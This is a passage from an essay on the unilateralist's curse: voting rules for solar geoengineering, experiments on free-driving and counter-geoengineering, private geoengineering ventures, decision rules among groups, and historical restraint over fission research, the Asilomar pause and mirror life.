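loss from too much ÷ (loss from too much + loss from too little).

With losses of 3 and 1, this is three quarters. To reduce the cooling, only the remaining quarter would be needed.

In the example, four of the five countries want at least 0.5 °C, so a proposal to go from none to 0.5 °C would pass with 80% of the vote. Only three want to go on to 1 °C, and 60% isn't enough to pass. Only one would vote to return to zero, and 20% is below the quarter needed for a reduction. The vote therefore settles at 0.5 °C, where the total loss is smallest.

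A slight increase in cooling hurts each person who already has enough three times as much as it helps each person who wants more. It therefore lowers the total loss only if those who want more outnumber the rest by more than three to one, which is the majority the rule requires. If too little cooling were instead three times as bad as too much, a quarter of the votes would be enough to increase it, and the countries would settle at 1.5 °C.

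Weitzman admits that his three-to-one ratio is somewhat arbitrary, and says a more cautious person might require a four-fifths majority and a less cautious one two thirds. The proof also assumes that every country finds an extra degree equally bad, although a flooded country and a cold one may not. But the rule has an advantage over most climate agreements, because countries don't have to divide up an enormous cost.

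Weitzman calls the proposal naive, since countries have hardly ever let an international vote bind them. The fifth country in the example has the least reason to accept such a vote, because it gets its ideal temperature if there are no rules.

### Students play the game

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested the free-driver model with 144 students at the University of Bologna. Each pair of students represented a country, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. After practicing in two-country games, the pairs played 15 rounds in groups of six.

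Every country began each round with 150 units of money and could buy up to 15 units of "production", which stood for cooling. Each unit cost its buyer 4, but the total affected every country. The ideal total was 2 for two countries in each group, 6 for two and 10 for two. Each country lost 10 for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. A country that wanted a higher total therefore gained 10 for every 4 it spent, and had good reason to keep buying until the total reached its ideal.

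The best total cooling for the group was 6, the theory predicted 10, and the students averaged 9.8. The countries that wanted the most did 86% of the cooling, and in more than a third of cases they divided the work exactly equally. The group earned 82% of the maximum possible. Countries with an ideal of 10 earned 115 per round, compared with 109 for those in the middle and 70 for those that wanted the least.

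Free driving still beat doing nothing, which would have earned the six countries about 75% of the maximum. In the five-country example, free driving was far worse than doing nothing because too much cooling was three times as bad as too little, whereas in the experiment the two were equally bad. Whether a complete ban is better than letting the keenest country decide therefore depends on how bad too much cooling is.

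The experiment left out side effects, sanctions and diplomacy (students could talk only to their partner), and only six groups played this version. But their behaviour was so close to the prediction that free driving looks like a real danger when nothing prevents it.

### When others can warm the planet back

A country that dislikes the cooling might try to cancel it. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss two ways to do so, neither of which exists yet: releasing something that warms the planet, or neutralizing the particles that cool it. They think this ability might deter a country from cooling the planet alone, but might also be politically destabilizing.

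Some countries would have a motive to develop a way to counter geoengineering. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) uses Russia as its example, because warming can reduce deaths from cold and lengthen growing seasons in countries that far north. It argues that the hopes for geoengineering depend on an unrealistic degree of cooperation without retaliation.

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) analyses a model with two countries. Each country's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one it prefers, and each pays for any cooling or warming it does. If both can push the temperature in either direction and they disagree strongly, the free driver loses control of the temperature, but the result is a "climate clash" in which one country cools, the other warms, and each has to push harder because of the other.

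Suppose country A wants 2 °C of cooling and country B wants none. Let each country's loss be the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants, plus half the square of its own intervention.

| Outcome | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools and B can't respond | 1.33 °C | 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.11 |
| A cools and B warms | 0.8 °C | 4.32 | 1.92 | 6.24 |
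| Both agree to do nothing | 0 °C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both agree on the best joint amount | 0.89 °C | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.22 |

In the clash, A cools the planet by 2.4 °C and B warms it by 1.6 °C. Both are worse off than when B couldn't respond, even though B gained an option.

The prospect of a clash can make A willing to negotiate. If B could not retaliate, A would reject a moratorium, a joint promise to do nothing, because it could get most of what it wanted alone. Since B can, A prefers a moratorium to a clash. Both countries would also accept the best joint amount of cooling, but B much prefers the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium wins when the countries disagree in this way, partly because doing nothing is the status quo. The power to retaliate would then replace too much cooling with too little, and the two countries' total loss would be 4, compared with 3.11 when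 A acts alone.

Abatayo and colleagues tested this too, by letting other groups of students buy negative production. The total averaged 5.97, very close to the ideal of 6, but it was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or below in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. Earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, half of what the theory predicted and far less than if nobody had done anything. Every type of country earned less than when only cooling was possible.

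The theory predicted that the countries would waste money by working against each other, and they did, but they lost twice as much because the total swung so widely. Each country had to guess what five others would do, and Abatayo and colleagues think that some held back to avoid an escalation, which made them harder to predict. This result should worry a government that relies on the threat of retaliation to keep the peace, because countries may misjudge one another even when they all want to stop at a reasonable temperature.

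### What small groups have done

No country has tried to cool the planet, but a few small groups have carried out or planned much smaller efforts. In April 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two weather balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. He had no permission from the Mexican government and no instruments to measure what happened to the gas. He then co-founded Make Sunsets, a company that launches similar balloons and sells "cooling credits".

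The balloons carried far too little sulfur dioxide to have any noticeable effect on the climate; Pinatubo released more than 10 million tonnes. People objected mainly because Iseman hadn't asked anyone. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent as a reason. Such a ban also applies to scientists who would have asked first.

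American states reacted later and more harshly. Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to alter the temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, with Florida making such releases a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believed a conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals, so the laws are poor evidence that anyone had weighed the risks of cooling against those of warming.

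The federal government has done less. Since the early 1970s, federal law has required anyone who modifies the weather in the United States to report it, but the law sets no safety test. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded that Make Sunsets explain where it launched its balloons and where it got its sulfur dioxide. That July a member of Congress introduced a bill to ban such releases nationwide.

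Harvard's researchers took a more cautious approach. Their project, SCoPEx, would have released up to 2 kg of material, such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon and measured how the particles behaved. They set up an independent advisory committee and planned a first flight over northern Sweden in 2021, only to test the equipment without releasing any material. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

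The 2021 flight posed almost no direct risk. Its opponents stopped it because they worried about where the research would lead and feared that the hope of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Those concerns are serious, but they apply to almost any research on solar geoengineering, however careful.

The largest private effort is Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in March 2023. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), it has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and systems for spreading and monitoring them, and it hopes to sell to governments. Douglas MacMartin, a Cornell researcher, thinks the company is moving much too fast. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations objected to its secrecy, complaining in Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) that nobody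 knows what the company intends to put into the stratosphere for profit.

Reports about Stardust's plans conflict. In March 2026, IO+ wrote that the company wanted to begin outdoor experiments as early as April. In April, Infobae reported that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, had promised not to run field tests until specific rules exist. If Stardust keeps that promise, it is acting more cautiously than Make Sunsets did, though it also has a commercial reason to look responsible because it needs governments as customers.

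By late 2026 the two companies had very different prospects. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left. Heatmap News (2026), in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, reported that researchers, advocates and funders had met privately in Iceland. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage and that governance is not keeping up.

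International rules remain weak. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention have adopted what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale use, but IO+ points out that it doesn't explicitly forbid small commercial research. The United States, where both companies are registered, has never joined the convention.

### Whether careful researchers left a gap

SCoPEx's test flight fell through in March 2021, Iseman launched his balloons 13 months later, and Stardust began the year after that. Someone making the replacement argument could use this sequence to blame the people who stopped SCoPEx, on the grounds that careless people took the place of the careful scientists who held back.

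There is little sign that SCoPEx's troubles prompted Iseman to act. He has said that he was partly inspired by a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire starts cooling the planet on his own. Private actors had also gone ahead before SCoPEx ran into trouble. Infobae reports that an American businessman put iron into the sea off western Canada in 2012, in a test that the United Nations said broke environmental rules.

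SCoPEx also probably would not have displaced either company. The Harvard team wanted to publish measurements, while Make Sunsets sells credits and Stardust hopes to sell a complete system. A balloon with 2 kg of chalk would not have taken their customers. It might even have helped them by making outdoor experiments seem normal, which the project's opponents feared.

Abstaining did leave the public with less independent knowledge. If Stardust offers a government its particles, officials will want to know how they behave in the real stratosphere, and SCoPEx could have given them some measurements that didn't come from the seller. This is a better argument for careful research than the claim that such research would keep careless people out. It supports small, open experiments whose results anyone can check, but not cooling the planet before somebody else does.

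Careful researchers haven't abandoned the subject, either. Harding and colleagues' study appeared nine months after SCoPEx ended, and David Keith, who co-wrote it, had helped lead that Harvard project. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Public institutions can therefore do some of the work that private companies claim nobody else will.

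The clearest harm from acting alone was to other researchers. Releasing a few grams of sulfur dioxide had no effect on the atmosphere, but it helped prompt Mexico to announce a ban that made no exception for better-run experiments. Scientists with permission and proper instruments can lose access to a whole country because someone else ran an experiment without them.

Yedvab compares geoengineering with the drug industry, where independent bodies decide whether a company may sell a new product. But drug regulators answer to one country or group of countries, whose patients will take the drug. No existing body can approve a product that everyone on Earth would receive.

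## Who should decide, and by what rule

No world body can approve a cooling programme or a self-spreading vaccine for everyone, so groups that can act alone need a rule for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, which applies to any group that wants the common good and could act, or block an action, regardless of what comparable groups think. Under it, such a group should become less willing to act or block, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse if every group followed the principle.

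### Three ways to conform

Groups can start by pooling their data and reasoning before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have moral status, shows how much scrutiny can help. If ten organizations each judge a harmful plan correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all ten reject it is only 35%. If criticism from inside and outside cuts each organization's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to 74%.

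Groups can't always pool their information. They may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as it would be for a laboratory that had found a way to make a virus deadlier. Even after seeing the same evidence, people may still disagree.

A group can instead correct its own estimate, by reasoning from the decisive case or setting a higher threshold for acting. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a theoretical reason to take other people's disagreement seriously. In 1976 he proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and whose conclusions are common knowledge among them, must reach the same conclusion. If staff learn that equally informed colleagues oppose a release and don't change their estimate at all, they are therefore assuming that they reason better or started from better beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the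 theorem has limited practical use, because real people start from different beliefs.

The remaining option is for a group to defer in its actions but keep its own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The laboratory's staff could keep believing that releasing the vaccine would save lives, and argue for it in public, but release it only if an agreed procedure approved. This takes less skill than correcting an estimate. It also keeps the staff's judgement useful to others, who would learn little from a vote if everyone had already adopted the majority's opinion.

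### Comparing the procedures

Almost any procedure that takes the decision away from the most optimistic group will avoid the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which only the tallest person able to act may decide. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person is as likely to be too cautious as too keen.

The table compares this procedure with others for five laboratories, assuming, as before, that true values and errors each typically vary by 1 percentage point and that good and bad opportunities are equally common.

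| How five laboratories decide | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 0.21 |
| One laboratory, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 0.28 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above about 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 0.35 |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 0.36 |
| Somebody knows the true value | 0.40 |

Letting one arbitrarily chosen scientist decide closes more than a third of the gap between the results under the curse and those under perfect knowledge, although it ignores four of the five estimates. But it would be hard to persuade anyone to obey a scientist chosen for being the tallest, for example, and nobody would correct a bad decider's errors. A majority vote does almost as well as full pooling and requires much less of each laboratory, which only has to say yes or no.

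Existing laws and customs can serve the same purpose. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content. Compliance was voluntary, and the publication of the horsepox paper later showed how much depends on the least strict journal. National laws have a similar weakness, because if each country decides for itself, the country with the most favorable view of an action will permit it.

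When no vote is possible, a group can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority would approve. This works less well than a real vote because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains groups that know they are more optimistic than most.

### Who gets a vote

Giving a vote only to the groups able to act can badly skew the result, though it seems natural because those groups are fairly easy to identify. Suppose 100 laboratories consider developing a vaccine whose release would have a true value of −1. With the usual errors in their estimates, about 84 judge it harmful and never develop it, and 16 judge it beneficial and do. The 16 laboratories able to release the vaccine would vote unanimously in favour, although all 100 together would vote 84 to 16 against.

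Bostrom and colleagues also raise a moral objection to restricting the vote to groups capable of acting. If two of three such groups favour an action that will affect millions of people, and nearly all of those people oppose it, their majority seems a weak reason to go ahead. The vote could instead go to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge. These options conflict when the public knows little about virology and the virologists all trained together.

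There are also reasons to deny some parties a vote. Imagine that five countries could cool the planet, and four agree to accept a majority decision. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence what the others do without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it gives countries a reason to promise to accept the result, but doesn't stop the fifth from cooling the planet alone. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether such a country should have a vote.

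### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a community should have to agree before it acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib) weighs two costs. External costs are what a person expects to suffer from other people's decisions. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because everyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best rule requires agreement from the number of people that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

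The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply near unanimity. If any four of five landowners can approve a plan, one who demands too much can be left out. If all five must approve, each can hold out for most of the gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a book chapter on Econlib, mentions towns where the owners of 20% of nearby property can block a change in how a plot is used. Getting the consent of 80% is much easier than getting everyone's.

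Buchanan and Tullock thought that people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them, which appears to favour a strict rule for catastrophic risks. But they also counted the bargains that people fail to reach as a cost of deciding. In a pandemic, that would include the people who died while governments negotiated.

They also distinguished letting any member commit the whole community from appointing one person to decide. If any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, the town would repair far too many roads. The average taxpayer is better off if the town appoints one road commissioner. Unilateral action is an example of the first arrangement, and the distinction matters a great deal when time is short.

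Suppose five governments are considering a release that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each judges it correctly 84% of the time. The first approval is immediate, and each additional one takes a month. A bad release does the same harm whenever it happens, but a good one loses part of its value with each month of delay. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, compared with a perfect and instant decision.

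| Rule | No loss from delay | 5% lost per month | 20% lost per month | 50% lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one government may approve | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Any two must approve | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Any three must approve | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| All five must approve | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| One government, named in advance, decides | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

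When there is plenty of time, requiring a majority of three approvals works best. As delay becomes more damaging, requiring two becomes better, and eventually letting any one government approve is better than either. But a decider named in advance is just as fast as any one government and makes about half the error. Urgency therefore supports appointing someone before the emergency much more strongly than it supports letting whoever feels most confident go ahead.

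The best rule depends on the stakes as well as the speed. If a bad release did three times as much harm as a good one did good, requiring three approvals would again be the best of these rules at a loss of 20% a month. In Weitzman's vote on cooling the planet, the required majority depends on the stakes. A rule for emergencies would also have to account for speed.

Buchanan and Tullock noticed that if everybody sought the common good, and the common good were easy to identify, there would be little reason not to hand all decisions to one person. Well-meaning groups facing the unilateralist's curse seek the common good but cannot easily identify it. Voting helps them because five imperfect judges together know more than one, but they lose that benefit when there is no time to consult each other.

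It also matters what happens if nobody agrees. If everyone must agree before anyone acts, a single country can prevent a harmful action, but if everyone must agree to a ban, a single country can keep the action legal. The second rule applied in November 2026, when 128 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons and worked by consensus. Nearly 100 of them wanted a binding treaty soon, but The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The meeting agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, which may not be binding.

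### The case for mavericks

The main objection to conformity is that much past progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might therefore not be better off if people had always followed their principle, and they cite Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example of such dissent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. According to the essay, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in a 2013 draft of their paper that conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

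The essay also argues that a general rule of conformity would add to existing obstacles. People already defer to their friends and to the majority, institutions punish dissenters with lawsuits, prison or a lack of funding, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the essay claims that people already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of it. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should explain what harm it would do instead of citing the unilateralist's curse.

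That last demand is reasonable. A group told only that its plan is unilateral learns very little about the plan, because that objection includes no estimate of r, e or b.

The list of heroes is weaker evidence, because people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and no history book could include an action that ended civilization. Suppose 100 people act alone, and ten of them do 5 units of good each while 90 do 1 unit of harm each. The world ends up 40 units worse off, but a history book would be about the ten.

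Several of the heroes also weren't in the situation the curse describes. Tubman and the slaveholders were not well-meaning groups with different estimates of the same value. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, noting that many of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis could try handwashing on one ward and count the deaths. Petrov was the officer on duty, so judging the warning was his job, and he held back.

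Another commenter suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. This compromise would have protected Galileo's right to argue that the Earth moves, but it wouldn't have helped Ellsberg, because publishing was the action in dispute.

It is more useful to ask where the curse does most harm. Armstrong (2016) thinks, in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, that institutions already manage it in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for later trials, which exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs back ideas that most people think worthless, and society gains from the few that succeed.

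He expects the curse to matter most in three areas. One is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad result. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn from, and estimates of the risk vary widely because they rest on theory. Another is weak regulation, as when a company put lead into petrol in the 1920s and no government was equipped to stop it. The last is new technology, which usually spreads before anyone writes rules for it. A self-spreading human vaccine falls into all three areas, as do most of the actions in dispute here. Conformity can therefore be a good rule for a laboratory with a live virus even if it is a poor one for science in general.

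### The attempt to keep fission secret

In early 1939, Leo Szilárd asked other physicists not to publish measurements of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. If the number was high enough, a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the question in New York, disliked the idea but agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported related work. In April the group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons, and within days physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

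Szilárd's plan needed every capable group to cooperate. If six groups each independently had a 90% chance of keeping the secret, there was only a 53% chance that all six would. He was also asking competitors to give up credit for a discovery while trusting that nobody else would claim it.

The next attempt worked better because fewer people had to agree. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which could hold them back. By then much of Europe was at war, and scientists had stronger reasons to comply. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from this that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

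### Asilomar

Biologists had more success in 1974, after learning to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. After colleagues raised concerns, he and other leading researchers publicly asked laboratories to postpone the riskiest experiments. Bostrom and colleagues treat this moratorium as a case in which scientists created a new procedure for deciding together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that participants agreed to continue the research under strict guidelines, which influenced the US government's own rules.

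Several things made this pause easier than keeping fission secret. The people who proposed it were giving up their own experiments. They asked to stop specific experiments for months rather than years. A laboratory that waited could still publish later. Most of the scientists depended on a few public funders. The pause was also public, so nobody had to guess why others weren't publishing.

Asilomar was mainly about accidents in laboratories where scientists wanted to work safely. It did not stop the Soviet Union from later using genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

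### Mirror life

The current test of collective restraint is mirror life, a hypothetical organism built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade them and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms.

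*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who wanted to design and build mirror cells. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is pursuing this now.

Institutions have responded fairly quickly. Several American funders have said they won't pay for work aimed at mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, which called for a global forum to set limits. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations under four co-chairs, one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

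None of this binds everyone. Many of the funding rules don't cover private money, and by February 2026 no major scientific body had adopted a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

Mirror life should be easier to give up than fission was, because the organism itself would have hardly any use. But the steps towards it do have uses. Mirror-image molecules last longer in the body, which makes them attractive as drugs. A mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins, would make such molecules cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. A ban on mirror life would also have to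 last much longer than Asilomar's pause, which was needed for only a few months. If there were a 1% chance each year that some laboratory would break the ban, the chance of a breach within 30 years would be 26%.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against the kind of secrecy Szilárd favored for fission research. They say secrecy can't work for mirror life, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would make countries suspect one another. They want American scientists to share risk assessments openly, especially with China, and the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

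This is sound because the replacement argument doesn't apply. An American mirror bacterium wouldn't prevent a foreign one or protect anyone from it, and would only add another source of infection. The promise is harder to keep if officials come to believe that mirror life could be a controllable weapon, a belief Kalra and colleagues list among the reasons a country might pursue it.

### Between acting and abstaining

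A laboratory that accepts the case for conformity has options besides releasing its vaccine or abandoning it.

A small group can tell a competent body in confidence. The health ministry could then compare the vaccine with others and consult experts whom the staff don't know. Evans could have taken his horsepox plans to the World Health Organization committee on which he sat before doing the work. Disclosure fails if the secret leaks, or if the recipient does something the group didn't want. Rotblat confided only in colleagues, and Britain began to build a bomb. Disclosure also fails if the group keeps asking until somebody agrees, because the curse then applies to the bodies it asks. If five independent regulators are as fallible as the five laboratories were, a laboratory that needs only one approval for a release worth −1 will get that approval more than half the time.

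A small group can run a reversible trial, with stopping rules written beforehand and an outsider who has the power to enforce them. But if a self-spreading vaccine turns dangerous once in 100,000 infections, a contained trial with 300 people has a 0.3% chance of revealing it, while a release that infected 10 million would produce about 100 cases. Trials are useless when the first success can't be undone. Kalra and colleagues think this is true of mirror life, because the first working organism might also be the first that nobody could contain.

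Sometimes researchers can test a danger without creating it. Fady's organization wants experiments on whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria, using methods that don't bring anyone closer to building them. The evidence on immune recognition is less certain than the evidence on antibiotics, few of which worked against mirror bacteria in simulations. A group that wants to act should look hard for such tests before it asks for a trial that could create the danger.

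A group can also promise to hold back as long as comparable groups do, and groups can trade such promises. In the essay on digital minds, two organizations each favour a campaign that would undermine the other's, and both do better by agreeing on a patient approach that is neither's first choice. These bargains fail when nobody can check them or when one group has much more to gain by cheating. Conditional promises are also a mistake when another group's breach would give no reason to act, which is why Kalra and colleagues want an unconditional promise on mirror life.

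Finally, the group can prepare the capability and leave the decision to someone else. The staff could finish the safety tests, make enough doses and write a distribution plan, so that the ministry could act within weeks. In the original example, waiting for the institution left a total risk of about 3.1%, partly because 1 percentage point of the danger came during the delay. If preparation halved that amount, the total would fall to about 2.8%, the lowest of any option in the example.

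Preparing something without using it is often the best choice, but it has risks. A stockpile can leak, as the rabbit virus did from Wardang Island, and thieves could steal it. People who have spent years preparing something also tend to want to use it. For mirror life, preparation would itself be a catastrophe, or close to one.

### When the institution is slow or captured

All of these options depend to some extent on an institution that listens. If the ministry doesn't respond, the staff should consider whether it has refused or merely failed to answer, because a refusal is very different evidence from silence.

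Suppose the laboratory estimates that a release is worth +1. On the usual assumptions, it should expect a true value of only about 0.5, because a high estimate is partly luck. If an equally good and independent judge then examines the question and says no, the expected value falls to about 0.06, and a second such refusal would make it negative. If the ministry never examines the question, the expected value stays at 0.5. A group that says "we asked and they wouldn't act" should therefore make clear whether the ministry examined the question and said no or never examined it.

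When a regulator is captured, serving an industry or a minister instead of the public, both its approvals and its refusals are weaker evidence. Armstrong argues that when regulation is known to be corrupt, mismanaged or captured, developers have to take more responsibility themselves. He means that official approval doesn't excuse carelessness in such cases, just as it wouldn't have with leaded petrol. His argument doesn't justify ignoring a refusal. Before dismissing one, the laboratory should find an independent judge, preferably in another country, and agree in advance to accept the judge's answer.

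If the institution is slow, the staff can tell the ministry how much danger each month of delay adds, and ask it to name an official who may decide if a full review can't finish in time. If there is no such official and only days remain, the group has to compare r × e with b again. It should use estimates already lowered for the curse, and it will still lack the consent of the people it would infect.
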